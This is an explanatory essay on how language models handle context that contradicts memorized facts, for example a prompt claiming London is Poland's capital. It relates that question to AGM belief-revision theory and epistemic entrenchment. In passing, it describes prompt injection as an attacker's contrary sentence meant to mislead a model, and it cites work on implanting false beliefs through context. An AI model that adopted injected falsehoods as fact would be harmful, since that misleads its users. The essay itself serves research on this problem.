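# Epistemic entrenchment and language models: which memorized facts give way to contrary context

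## Memorized facts, contrary text and what counts as changing a belief

A language model memorizes facts in training and often encounters text that contradicts them. Researchers study this conflict with very short prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model has memorized Warsaw, but the prompt gives London. The model's answer shows which of the two it followed in that instance.

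Philosophers and logicians studied the general form of this problem long before language models existed. They ask which beliefs a reasoner should give up when new information contradicts them, and their theory relies on epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up. If models have anything like this ordering, a contrary sentence should dislodge some memorized facts easily and others hardly ever. Testing this requires experiments, and their results are easy to misread because a model can write "London" for several different reasons.

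The Poland prompt comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They took 248 country-capital pairs and combined each country with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts of the same form. Capitals work well here because each question has one stored answer and one answer in the text, and the two are easy to tell apart.

The right answer is more debatable. The model should follow the sentence if an operator added it to update the model, but ignore it if an attacker added it to mislead the model (a prompt injection). *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a football example of a useful update. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model that finished training before the final needs the prompt to correct it.

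Capitals change too. Equatorial Guinea moved its capital from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz by presidential decree in January 2026, according to AFP's *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026). A model whose training data stop in 2025 has Malabo in store, and the sentence "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Ciudad de la Paz" has exactly the form of the sentence about Poland and London. Nothing in the wording separates the correction from the falsehood. (Even the correction needs a qualification. A notice on the government's website, *El Gobierno impulsa el traslado progresivo de la Administración Central del Estado*, describes a transfer of state bodies from Malabo in stages.)

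Some tasks call for the answer given in the text, even if it is false. If a novel says that the capital of Poland is London, a model asked what the novel says should answer "London". *Task Matters* (2025) found that relying blindly on context can be especially harmful when a model serves as an evaluator, and it argues for methods that weigh context against memory according to the task.

### Weights and context

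A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) gives the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which a model gives "dog" a probability of more than 99%. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in older models, 150,000 in some newer ones), adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In the Poland prompt, the model assigns both "London" and "Warsaw" a probability of coming after "A:".

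The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. EleutherAI trained Pythia, a family of research models, on 300 billion tokens from a public collection called the Pile. The trained model contains no list of capitals; it produces "Warsaw" because the weights make that word likely after text of that kind. A memorized fact is one that the model states correctly or consistently with no supporting text in the prompt, so it must come from the weights. Much of the literature calls this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters.

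A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text, so the prompts use the labels "Q:" and "A:" to make an answer the natural continuation. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models of both kinds and gave them all the same raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. This keeps differences in prompt format from affecting the comparison, but it tests the instruction-tuned models in a form somewhat unlike their ordinary use.

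Context is the text a model receives when someone uses it, as opposed to what it learned in training. It includes the user's question, the earlier conversation and, increasingly, documents that neither the user nor the developer wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that retrieval is attractive because pretraining takes months, facts go out of date in the meantime, and retrieval supplies new ones without retraining. Retrieval also makes contradictions between the context and the model's memory routine.

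### Where the contradiction lies

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, classify contradictions by where the two conflicting claims come from. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts a memorized fact. Their survey attributes these conflicts mainly to changes in the world since training and to misinformation in the text. *ReCon* (2026), which uses an existing set of conflicting passages called ConflictBank, has a further category for words with more than one meaning. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of Georgia and given a passage about the American state. Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct, so the model can keep both facts once it works out which Georgia the question means.

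Two passages in the context can also contradict each other, whatever the model has memorized. For example, the country overview on the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* page gives Malabo as the capital, and its next sentence reports the decree in favour of Ciudad de la Paz. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflict within the context and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came earlier. Because this bias concerns the order of the evidence, an experiment that shows a model two disagreeing passages may reveal little about how firmly the model holds any belief.

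The contradiction may lie entirely within the model's weights. Training data contain contradictions, so a model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) and other work call this intra-memory conflict. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, expects it mostly where facts change over time or depend on the viewpoint, and less where a fact has only one possible version. Intra-memory conflict complicates the Poland test because a model that answers "Malabo" to one phrasing and "Ciudad de la Paz" to another before it has seen any document has no single memorized answer for a document to overturn.

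### Belief in a thin sense

Saying that a model revises its beliefs invites the objection that it has none. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a mind may represent things without believing them, and that belief in the full sense is held to a standard of truth. It therefore finds it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief.

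Studying revision requires only a thin sense of belief, in which a model believes something to the extent that it asserts it, reasons from it and maintains it under challenge. This implies nothing about inner experience. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for a similar purpose in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that his framework is deliberately neutral on whether these are genuine beliefs.

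A belief in this sense also doesn't have to be true. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, define a model's belief as any proposition it treats as true. Their example is a model that treats swallows as fish and concludes that they have gills. Kortukov and colleagues describe a model whose stored answer was that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document in the prompt correctly gave the disease as cholera. The term "memorized fact" therefore includes some false beliefs, which are the ones that most need to give way.

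Assertion is the easiest part to test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a proposition if, roughly, it consistently outputs it when asked. A model that merely repeated the proposition would pass that test. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to make a model believe, for instance, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then gave it tasks that depended on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also put the model under pressure by telling it to answer from first principles or by having a second model argue against the false fact for four turns.

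One of their methods used only context, with a persuasive text placed ahead of the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B asserted the false facts and, except where they were egregiously false, reasoned from them in the practical tasks. But it often abandoned them when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that its underlying belief had not changed. Such cases can also be described as role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. A model that answers "London" may be doing this, and its answer to the bare Poland prompt doesn't show whether it is.

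Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead, and ask that a representation meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before it counts as belief-like. A belief in the behavioural sense has to predict behaviour, whether or not any such representation exists. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.8 and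 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for less capable ones.

This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, though the cases were uncertain judgements and not memorized facts. However, much of the early evidence on conflict between memorized facts and context comes from Pythia and GPT-2 (OpenAI's models of 2019). These models are small and old, and talking about their "beliefs" is more of a convenience.

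Smolin and Wilder also separate the beliefs of a model (a set of weights) from those of an instance (the weights together with a particular text in the context). They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. In the Poland prompt, the belief that Warsaw is the capital belongs to the model. If the model adopts London from the context, that belief belongs to the instance. Reading the sentence doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to Warsaw once the sentence is deleted or a new conversation begins. A person who accepts a correction will usually still remember it the next day, but a model that accepts one in context has to be given it again in each new conversation.

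### Counting the answers

Two measures summarize how a model behaves over many conflict prompts. The context-following rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the answer stated in the context, and the retention rate is the share on which it gives its memorized answer. The two rates can sum to less than one because the model can write something else.

How often this happens depends on the task and the scoring. Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence and looked for either city in it. At least 80% of the sentences contained one of the two, so up to 20% contained neither. Fouilhé and colleagues let the model write up to ten tokens and searched for the names, and they also compared the probabilities of the two names directly, which forces a choice. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on retention (a correlation of 0.98) and less well on context-following (0.73), mainly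 because a model that writes freely sometimes produces a third answer.

When given real documents, a model can often drop its old answer without adopting the correct one. Kortukov and colleagues gave Llama2-7B passages that corrected its wrong answers. On average across six sets of questions, the model kept its old answer 1.6% of the time and switched to the correct one 77.0% of the time. In the remaining 21.3%, it dropped the old answer but still got the question wrong. We therefore can't infer from the 1.6% alone that the model took in the correction in all other cases.

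The rates also don't show how close the two answers were in probability. Suppose a model gives "London" a probability of 0.55 and "Warsaw" 0.40. If it always writes the more probable answer, that prompt counts the same as one where "Warsaw" had a probability near zero.

### Learning a fact and revising one

Suppose a model has never stored who wrote a certain novel. If the prompt names the wrong author and the model repeats the name, it has accepted the context without giving up a stored belief. Logicians call this expansion, which means adding a belief without removing any. Revision means adding a belief and removing whatever contradicts it. Answering "London" because the prompt says so is revision only if the model had stored "Warsaw". The output looks the same in both cases, and both raise the context-following rate.

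A model can have a low retention rate because it never memorized the facts being tested. Fouilhé and colleagues tested capitals and five other relations, including book authorship, and also asked for each fact with no false sentence in the prompt. In that condition, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights recalled 0% of the book authors. The smaller models' retention rate on authors under conflict was close to zero because they had no memorized answers to retain, so it isn't evidence that they defer to what they read. Models of 1.4 billion weights or more recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages unaided, so a false sentence about those usually contradicted a fact the model had memorized.

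A little arithmetic shows how the confusion arises. Let *k* be the share of facts that the model can state without help, and *r* the share of those that it keeps when the context contradicts them. If it never produces the true answer under conflict to a question it could not answer before, then

retention rate = *k* × *r*.

Entrenchment concerns *r*, the share of its memorized facts that a model retains, but the retention rate also depends on *k*, the share of all the facts that it has memorized. When *k* is zero, the retention rate is zero, whatever the value of *r*. A model that has memorized 20% of the facts and retains three quarters of those has a retention rate of 15%, the same as a model that has memorized all the facts and retains only 15% of them.

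However, a model may know something about a fact that it fails to state. Fouilhé and colleagues made the models choose between the true answer and a random false one that had not appeared in the prompt. Every model picked the true answer at least half the time on every relation. Chance alone would give half, so the lowest scores are not evidence of knowledge. Higher scores suggest that a model can have partial knowledge of a fact that it doesn't produce when it writes freely. For such a fact, the distinction between learning and revising is unclear.

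The usual precaution is to question the model first. Xu and colleagues call it crucial to pick test items that match what the model being tested knows, and *ReCon* first asks each question without documents, since different models may answer it differently. The resulting tests can differ a good deal between models. Kortukov and colleagues found 6,916 conflicts for Llama2-7B and 4,996 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B among the same 12,836 items from the Natural Questions collection.

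Kortukov and colleagues kept any wrong answer that contradicted the document, but a wrong answer may be either a memorized error or a guess. Some of the old answers that Llama2-7B readily dropped could have been guesses. Asking the same question several times in different wordings would help tell the two apart, since a guess is likely to vary more than a memorized error.

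## Epistemic entrenchment in the logic of belief change

A new sentence often contradicts several beliefs jointly without contradicting any one of them alone. Someone who reads that Kraków is the capital of Poland could still believe that Warsaw is a capital if they gave up the belief that Poland has only one. (South Africa has three capitals.) They could also restore consistency by giving up the belief about Warsaw, and logic alone doesn't favour either change.

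Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives an example with more claims that could be given up. A database contains the claims that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that the bird comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. Together these entail that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Removing any one of the four claims would resolve the contradiction. Anyone who removes the claim that all European swans are white must also decide how much of it to keep, since this bird may be the only exception or other Swedish swans may be exceptions too.

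Epistemic entrenchment provides the information needed for such choices. It belongs to AGM theory, the standard logic of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985. *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) then connected the theory's rules to entrenchment orderings.

### Belief sets and three ways of changing them

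AGM theory represents the beliefs of an ideal reasoning agent as a set of sentences, *K*, called a belief set. This set is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains every sentence its members together entail. An agent that believes Warsaw is Poland's capital also believes that Poland has a capital, that Warsaw or Kraków is its capital, and infinitely many other things.

No person or model reasons this well. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who supplied much of the formal framework in the 1970s, answered that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). On this reading, a model that accepts a sentence but misses one of its consequences has failed to live up to a commitment. That failure of reasoning is not evidence of which beliefs the model holds most firmly.

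Besides expansion (written *K* + *a*), which only adds, and revision (*K* ∗ *a*), which also removes what conflicts, the theory has a third operation. Contraction (*K* ÷ *a*) removes the sentence *a* along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer entail it. Because a belief set is closed, expansion adds everything that then follows as well as *a* itself. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two, with ¬*a* standing for "not *a*":

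*K* ∗ *a* = (*K* ÷ ¬*a*) + *a*

To accept that Kraków is the capital, the agent first stops believing that Kraków is not the capital, a step called contraction, and then adds the new sentence. Only the contraction is difficult, because afterwards the new sentence contradicts nothing the agent still believes.

There are usually several ways to carry out a contraction. AGM theory therefore doesn't define a single correct result, but lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational result should meet. Revision has six basic ones:

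- **Closure:** *K* ∗ *a* is closed under logical consequence.
- **Success:** *K* ∗ *a* contains *a*.
- **Inclusion:** *K* ∗ *a* contains nothing that is not in *K* + *a*.
- **Vacuity:** if *K* does not contain ¬*a*, then *K* ∗ *a* is the same as *K* + *a*.
- **Consistency:** *K* ∗ *a* is consistent unless *a* contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** if *a* and *b* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *a* is the same as *K* ∗ *b*.

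Two supplementary postulates concern revision by a conjunction. Together they require that if a sentence *b* is consistent with the agent's beliefs after revising by *a*, then revising by "*a* and *b*" in one step gives the same beliefs as revising by *a* and simply adding *b*. The postulates therefore link the agent's responses to different inputs.

Extensionality makes the wording of the input irrelevant. "Kraków is the capital of Poland" and "It is false that Kraków is not the capital of Poland" must lead to the same beliefs, because they have the same logical content.

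Under the success postulate, the agent accepts every new sentence, and entrenchment only determines which existing beliefs it gives up. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls success the most controversial of the six postulates. Logicians have also developed systems in which the agent can reject a new sentence, as in *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001).

Contraction has eight postulates, most of them close counterparts of those for revision. The most disputed is recovery, which requires that if an agent removes a belief and then adds it back, all the agent's original beliefs return. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells them that she did have a child. Under recovery, they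 would have to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, though their only source for either was the novel. The dispute matters little for contradictory input, because Gärdenfors shows that a contraction without recovery still produces a revision that satisfies all the revision postulates.

An agent would satisfy all eight revision postulates even if, whenever a new sentence contradicted its beliefs, it discarded them all and kept only that sentence and its logical consequences. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls such a revision amnesic. So the postulates don't require an agent that learns about Kraków to go on believing that Paris is in France. What it keeps depends on how entrenched its beliefs are.

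### Five conditions on entrenchment

*p* ≤ *q* means that *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, and *p* < *q* means that *q* is more entrenched than *p*. ⊢ means "entails", and ∧ means "and". An entrenchment ordering for a belief set *K* has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *s*, then *p* ≤ *s* | The ordering has no cycles of strict preference |
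| Dominance | If *p* ⊢ *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences |
| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ *p* ∧ *q* or *q* ≤ *p* ∧ *q* | "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, *p* is not in *K* exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for every *q* | The sentences at the bottom are those the agent does not believe |
| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for every *q*, then ⊢ *p* | Only logical truths are at the top |

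Dominance follows from closure. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". An agent that learns the year is wrong can give up the first sentence and keep the second, but it can't do the reverse, because a closed belief set that contains the first also contains the second. Giving up a consequence therefore requires giving up any belief that entails it, so the consequence must be at least as hard to remove. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, put this in terms of determination. A rational agent knows that it can't keep *p* without *q*, so it should be at least as determined to keep *q* as *p*.

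The reason for conjunctiveness is similar. An agent that gives up "*p* and *q*" has to give up *p* or *q*, so the conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of them. By dominance, it can't be more entrenched than either, so it is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two.

Entrenchment differs from probability. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.81, lower than either. Adding beliefs to a conjunction doesn't lower its entrenchment unless one of them is less entrenched than the others. Gärdenfors also allows that an agent may be fully certain of everything in its belief set and still find some of those beliefs more entrenched than others. The probability that a model gives to "Warsaw" is therefore not a measure of entrenchment, though the two may be related.

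Transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness together make every pair of sentences comparable. By conjunctiveness, either *p* or *q* is no more entrenched than their conjunction, and by dominance the conjunction is no more entrenched than the other sentence. So, by transitivity, either *p* ≤ *q* or *q* ≤ *p*. This is a strong requirement, because the agent must either rank the belief that Warsaw is Poland's capital against the belief that copper conducts electricity or hold the two exactly tied. Lindström and Rabinowicz drop the requirement and let some beliefs be incomparable. The theory then no longer determines a unique result, since the same input can lead to several equally reasonable belief sets.

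To test the ordering behaviourally, an experimenter can tell the agent that *p* and *q* are not both true, without saying which is false. If the agent keeps *q* and gives up *p*, then *q* is more entrenched. Rott describes this kind of entrenchment as a preference revealed by the agent's choices, much as economists infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases. An experimenter could run the test on a model without knowing how the model stores its facts.

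### From an ordering to a revision

Given an entrenchment ordering, a simple rule determines what the agent believes after any consistent input. The rule uses "*a* implies *q*", written *a* → *q*, which logicians count as false only when *a* is true and *q* is false. In the form that Lindström and Rabinowicz give, the agent believes *q* after revising by *a* exactly when

(*a* → ¬*q*) < (*a* → *q*)

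The sentence *a* → *q* rules out *a* without *q*, and *a* → ¬*q* rules out *a* with *q*, so together they rule out every way *a* could be true. Once the agent accepts *a*, one of the two possibilities must hold. If the agent was more reluctant to admit *a* without *q*, it concludes that *q* is true.

Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, gives an equivalent procedure in which the agent keeps every belief that is more entrenched than ¬*a*, adds *a*, and then adds everything that follows. The procedures are equivalent because ¬*a* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of *a* → *q* and *a* → ¬*q*, so it is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. If that is *a* → ¬*q*, then *a* → *q* is more entrenched than ¬*a*, so the agent keeps *a* → *q* and combines it with *a* to get *q*.

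Huber also states the theorem that links the ordering to the postulates, crediting it to work by Gärdenfors, alone and with Makinson. A revision operation satisfies all eight revision postulates if and only if it is generated by an ordering that meets the five conditions. An agent that revises as AGM theory requires therefore behaves as though it had an entrenchment ordering, whether or not it stores one.

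The theorem also creates a risk of circular explanation. If the only evidence that Warsaw is entrenched is that the agent kept it, we can't explain why the agent kept it by saying it was entrenched. The claim has content only because one ordering has to cover all of the agent's choices. An agent that gives up *p* to keep *q*, and *q* to keep *s*, must also give up *p* to keep *s*. If the agent's choices break this pattern, no entrenchment ordering fits them.

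### Warsaw and Kraków

Suppose that an agent has two beliefs about Poland, together with everything they entail:

- *p*: Warsaw is Poland's capital.
- *r*: Kraków and Warsaw are not both its capital.

These imply that Kraków is not the capital. The agent then receives the input *a*, "Kraków is its capital". Three sentences matter besides *p*: ¬*a*, which the input contradicts; *a* → *p*, "if Kraków is the capital, Warsaw is too", which the agent believes because it believes *p*; and *a* → ¬*p*, which is logically equivalent to *r*.

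Entrenchment levels run upwards from 0, the level of everything the agent doesn't believe. In this example, *p*, *a* → *p* and ¬*a* are at level 1, and *r* is at level 3. These levels satisfy the five conditions. For instance, ¬*a* is equivalent to the conjunction of *a* → *p* and *r*, so it has to be at level 1, the lower of their levels.

The agent keeps *p*, the belief that Warsaw is the capital, only if *a* → *p* is more entrenched than *a* → ¬*p*. Since *a* → *p* is at level 1 and *a* → ¬*p* is at level 3, the agent gives up *p* and adopts ¬*p*. It keeps *r* because *a* → *r*, which is equivalent to *r*, is at level 3, while *a* → ¬*r*, which is equivalent to *a* → *p*, is at level 1. The agent now believes that Kraków is the capital and Warsaw is not.

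Different levels give different results:

| Ordering | *a* → *p* | *r* | ¬*a* | *p* | Beliefs after the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Kraków is a capital and Warsaw is not |
| Reversed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Kraków and Warsaw are both capitals |
| Tie | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Kraków is a capital; no view on Warsaw |

In the reversed ordering, the agent would rather accept that Poland has two capitals than give up the belief that Warsaw is one. This is odd for Poland but sensible for South Africa, where someone who knows that Pretoria is a capital and then reads that Cape Town is one should keep both beliefs.

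When *a* → *p* and *r* are equally entrenched, neither is more entrenched than ¬*a*, so the agent gives up both *p* and *r*. It then believes that Kraków is a capital and has no opinion about Warsaw. If all the agent's beliefs, apart from logical truths, are equally entrenched, the revision is amnesic.

These results make conflict experiments harder to interpret. Asked for the capital, the agent would name Kraków both in the original case, where it believes Warsaw is not the capital, and in the tie, where it has only stopped believing that Warsaw is. In the reversed case, its beliefs would support either answer. Because the success postulate requires the agent to accept the new sentence in every case, it can keep its belief about Warsaw only by accepting both cities as capitals. A model that answers "Warsaw" because it has rejected the sentence in its prompt violates this AGM postulate.

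The theory also covers only a single revision. Huber illustrates this with Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always reliable. She learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, and gives up her least entrenched belief, the one about Wednesday. Tuesday then turns out to be sunny. She must now doubt either that forecasts are reliable or that she heard this one correctly. The theory gave her a new belief set but no new entrenchment ordering, so it doesn't determine which she should doubt.

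Later theories also update the ordering, but the simple proposal of changing it as little as possible has strange results. Rott describes an agent with no initial beliefs that learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. Under this proposal, the agent ends up with no opinion on whether Fred is red, though learning that he is not a bird has no bearing on his colour. Spohn's ranking functions, which give the levels a numerical meaning, offer another approach to repeated revision.

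### When the less entrenched belief survives

Gärdenfors and Makinson summarize their approach by saying that an agent gives up the sentences "having the lowest degrees of epistemic entrenchment". Rott quotes this summary and several similar statements, and argues that it misdescribes the theory. Two beliefs may jointly contradict the input, and the agent may keep the less entrenched one.

Rott's example has the same logical form as the Kraków case and differs only in its levels. Here *p* is at level 1, *r* and ¬*a* are at level 2, and *a* → *p* is at level 3. The agent holds its belief that Warsaw is the capital loosely because it suspects that the capital may be a third city, such as Poznań. But it is very reluctant to think that Kraków could be the capital without Warsaw also being the capital. Then it learns that Kraków is the capital.

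Under Huber's procedure, the agent keeps only beliefs that are more entrenched than ¬*a*, which is at level 2. It gives up *p* and *r* but keeps *a* → *p*. When it then adds *a*, it can derive *p* again from *a* and *a* → *p*. It therefore ends up believing *p* (Warsaw), which was at level 1, but has lost *r*, which was at level 2.

A defender of the slogan can reply that this compares the wrong pair of beliefs. Together, *p* and *r* mean that Warsaw is the capital and Kraków is not, but the input contradicts only the second part. The defender would instead compare *a* → *p* and *r*, which are together equivalent to ¬*a*. Revision gives up *r*, the less entrenched of these two. Rott accepts that the anomaly can't arise for such a pair, because the definition of entrenchment excludes it. He also mentions that someone might find a more "global" version of the slogan that doesn't compare beliefs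 two at a time.

This reply saves the formal rule, which Rott never disputed, but gives up the simple picture in which the agent ranks the conflicting beliefs and drops the weakest. To predict whether the belief that Warsaw is the capital survives, we need to know how firmly the agent believes that if Kraków is the capital, Warsaw is too, not just how entrenched *p* and *r* are. That depends on the input as well as the fact, so the belief about Warsaw might survive a sentence about Kraków but not one about Poznań. A single score for each memorized fact therefore can't fully describe an entrenchment ordering.

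Rott also argues against the idea that AGM theory tells the agent to change its beliefs as little as possible. The Kraków case has two main outcomes. If the agent keeps the belief that Warsaw is the capital, it preserves *a* → *p*, which it would otherwise lose, but gains the belief that both cities are capitals. If it gives up that belief, it preserves *r* but gains the belief that Kraków is the capital and Warsaw is not. Neither set of changes contains the other. Rott proves that the same is true of any two distinct, logically closed belief sets that an agent could adopt in response to a contradictory input, so comparing what each would add and remove never shows that one is the smaller change. Judging the size of a change requires a further standard, and an entrenchment ordering is one candidate.

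### Where the ordering comes from

The five conditions restrict the form of the ordering but leave almost entirely open which beliefs rank higher. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief change in computing, that the theory needs such an ordering but gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. The theory's founders and their predecessors did have views on what makes a belief worth keeping.

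For Gärdenfors, entrenchment reflects how useful a belief is for planning, scientific investigation and reasoning in general. He earlier called it "epistemic importance" in Gärdenfors (1984), *Epistemic importance and minimal changes of belief*. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the basic idea as giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and overall informational value. An agent that has to choose between a law of nature and a single factual statement should therefore generally keep the law.

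Dominance prevents the ordering from simply ranking beliefs by explanatory power. The law that all European swans are white entails that the bird in the trap is white if it is a European swan, so the law can't be more entrenched than that consequence, however much more it explains. The law can still be more entrenched than the claim that the bird is a swan, which it doesn't entail, so an agent who finds that the bird is black may decide that it isn't a swan. Klee, in *Problems with formal models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories*, argues more broadly that three of the proposed conditions produce "inappropriately bizarre results" when the ordering is meant to capture theoretical importance.

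Levi also appeals to informational value, which he separates from certainty. An inquirer may be equally certain of two beliefs but lose more by giving up one of them, because it helps more with the questions they care about. The ordering then depends partly on the inquirer's interests. A historian of Poland and a tourist could hold the same beliefs about Kraków and reasonably give up different ones.

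W. V. Quine argued that beliefs resist revision because of their connections to other beliefs. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he pictured our beliefs as a connected whole that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the whole, we can restore agreement in many ways. We would readily give up a belief near the edge, such as that there are brick houses on Elm Street, because little else depends on it. Changing a law of physics would force changes throughout the system, so we prefer to revise other beliefs first. Quine and J. S. Ullian later called this structure the web of belief. A belief's centrality, in this sense, is how many other beliefs would have to change if we gave it up. Researchers can test whether more central beliefs are harder to revise in language models.

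Quine held that no belief is immune to revision, not even a law of logic, whereas the maximality and dominance conditions in AGM theory put logical truths permanently at the top of the entrenchment ordering. He also wanted the revised system to be simple, fit experience, and disturb the old one as little as possible. Rott observes that belief revision theorists have formalized little beyond the last of these aims. Their postulates concern how the new beliefs relate to the old ones and generally don't address whether either set is true.

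A belief might also resist change because of the reasons behind it. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes programs that record the justifications for each belief. If a belief loses one justification, the program keeps it as long as it has another that doesn't depend on the first, and drops it when none remain. An entrenchment ordering alone doesn't record such reasons. In the Cleopatra example, the beliefs in a son and a daughter should be given up together because they came from the same novel, but their levels of entrenchment don't show this. Doyle argues that the two approaches are closer than their supporters had supposed, since a program that chooses which assumption to abandon does something much like computing an entrenchment ordering.

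Neither these accounts nor the five conditions refer to how often the agent has encountered a claim. An ordering could satisfy all five conditions and still rank a fact repeated in a million documents below one that appeared in a single document. If a model retains common facts better than rare ones, that is an empirical finding about the model that neither follows from AGM theory nor conflicts with it.

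However, raw frequency can't serve as an entrenchment ordering. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is a far more common sentence than its consequence "Warsaw or Kraków is the capital of Poland", which hardly anyone has reason to write. Ranking by frequency would therefore put the consequence below the sentence that entails it, which violates dominance. One repair is to rank each belief by the largest number *n* such that the facts seen at least *n* times together entail it. The disjunction then ranks at least as high as the statement about Warsaw. This repair presupposes an agent that draws the consequences of what it has memorized, which is a strong assumption to make about a language model.

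Frequency is closer to another philosophical sense of "entrenchment", which Nelson Goodman introduced in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem he addressed, which is that more than one hypothesis always seems equally well confirmed by the available data. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds not examined before the date. Goodman preferred "green" because people have a much longer record of using it to make predictions about new cases, and he called a predicate with such a record well entrenched.

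Goodman's entrenchment belongs to predicates and helps to choose which hypothesis to adopt, whereas entrenchment in AGM theory belongs to whole sentences and helps to choose which existing beliefs to give up. Goodman's version resembles a count of training examples in that both depend on past use. But he counted how often people had projected a predicate from examined cases to unexamined ones, and a sentence copied across thousands of web pages in a model's training data may never have been used that way.

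## When new information may be refused: ranks, odds and predictions for models

An agent in AGM theory accepts every new sentence, so an entrenchment ordering alone can't predict how often or for which facts a model will refuse one. Yet most experiments on language models measure whether the model accepts the contrary sentence.

A defender of the theory could reply that conflict experiments mostly measure whether a model accepts new information, a step that comes before revision. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, grant that the success postulate makes sense if an agent revises by a sentence only after accepting it. But an agent doesn't always accept what it observes. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't change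 her mind after one experiment, though she might after several.

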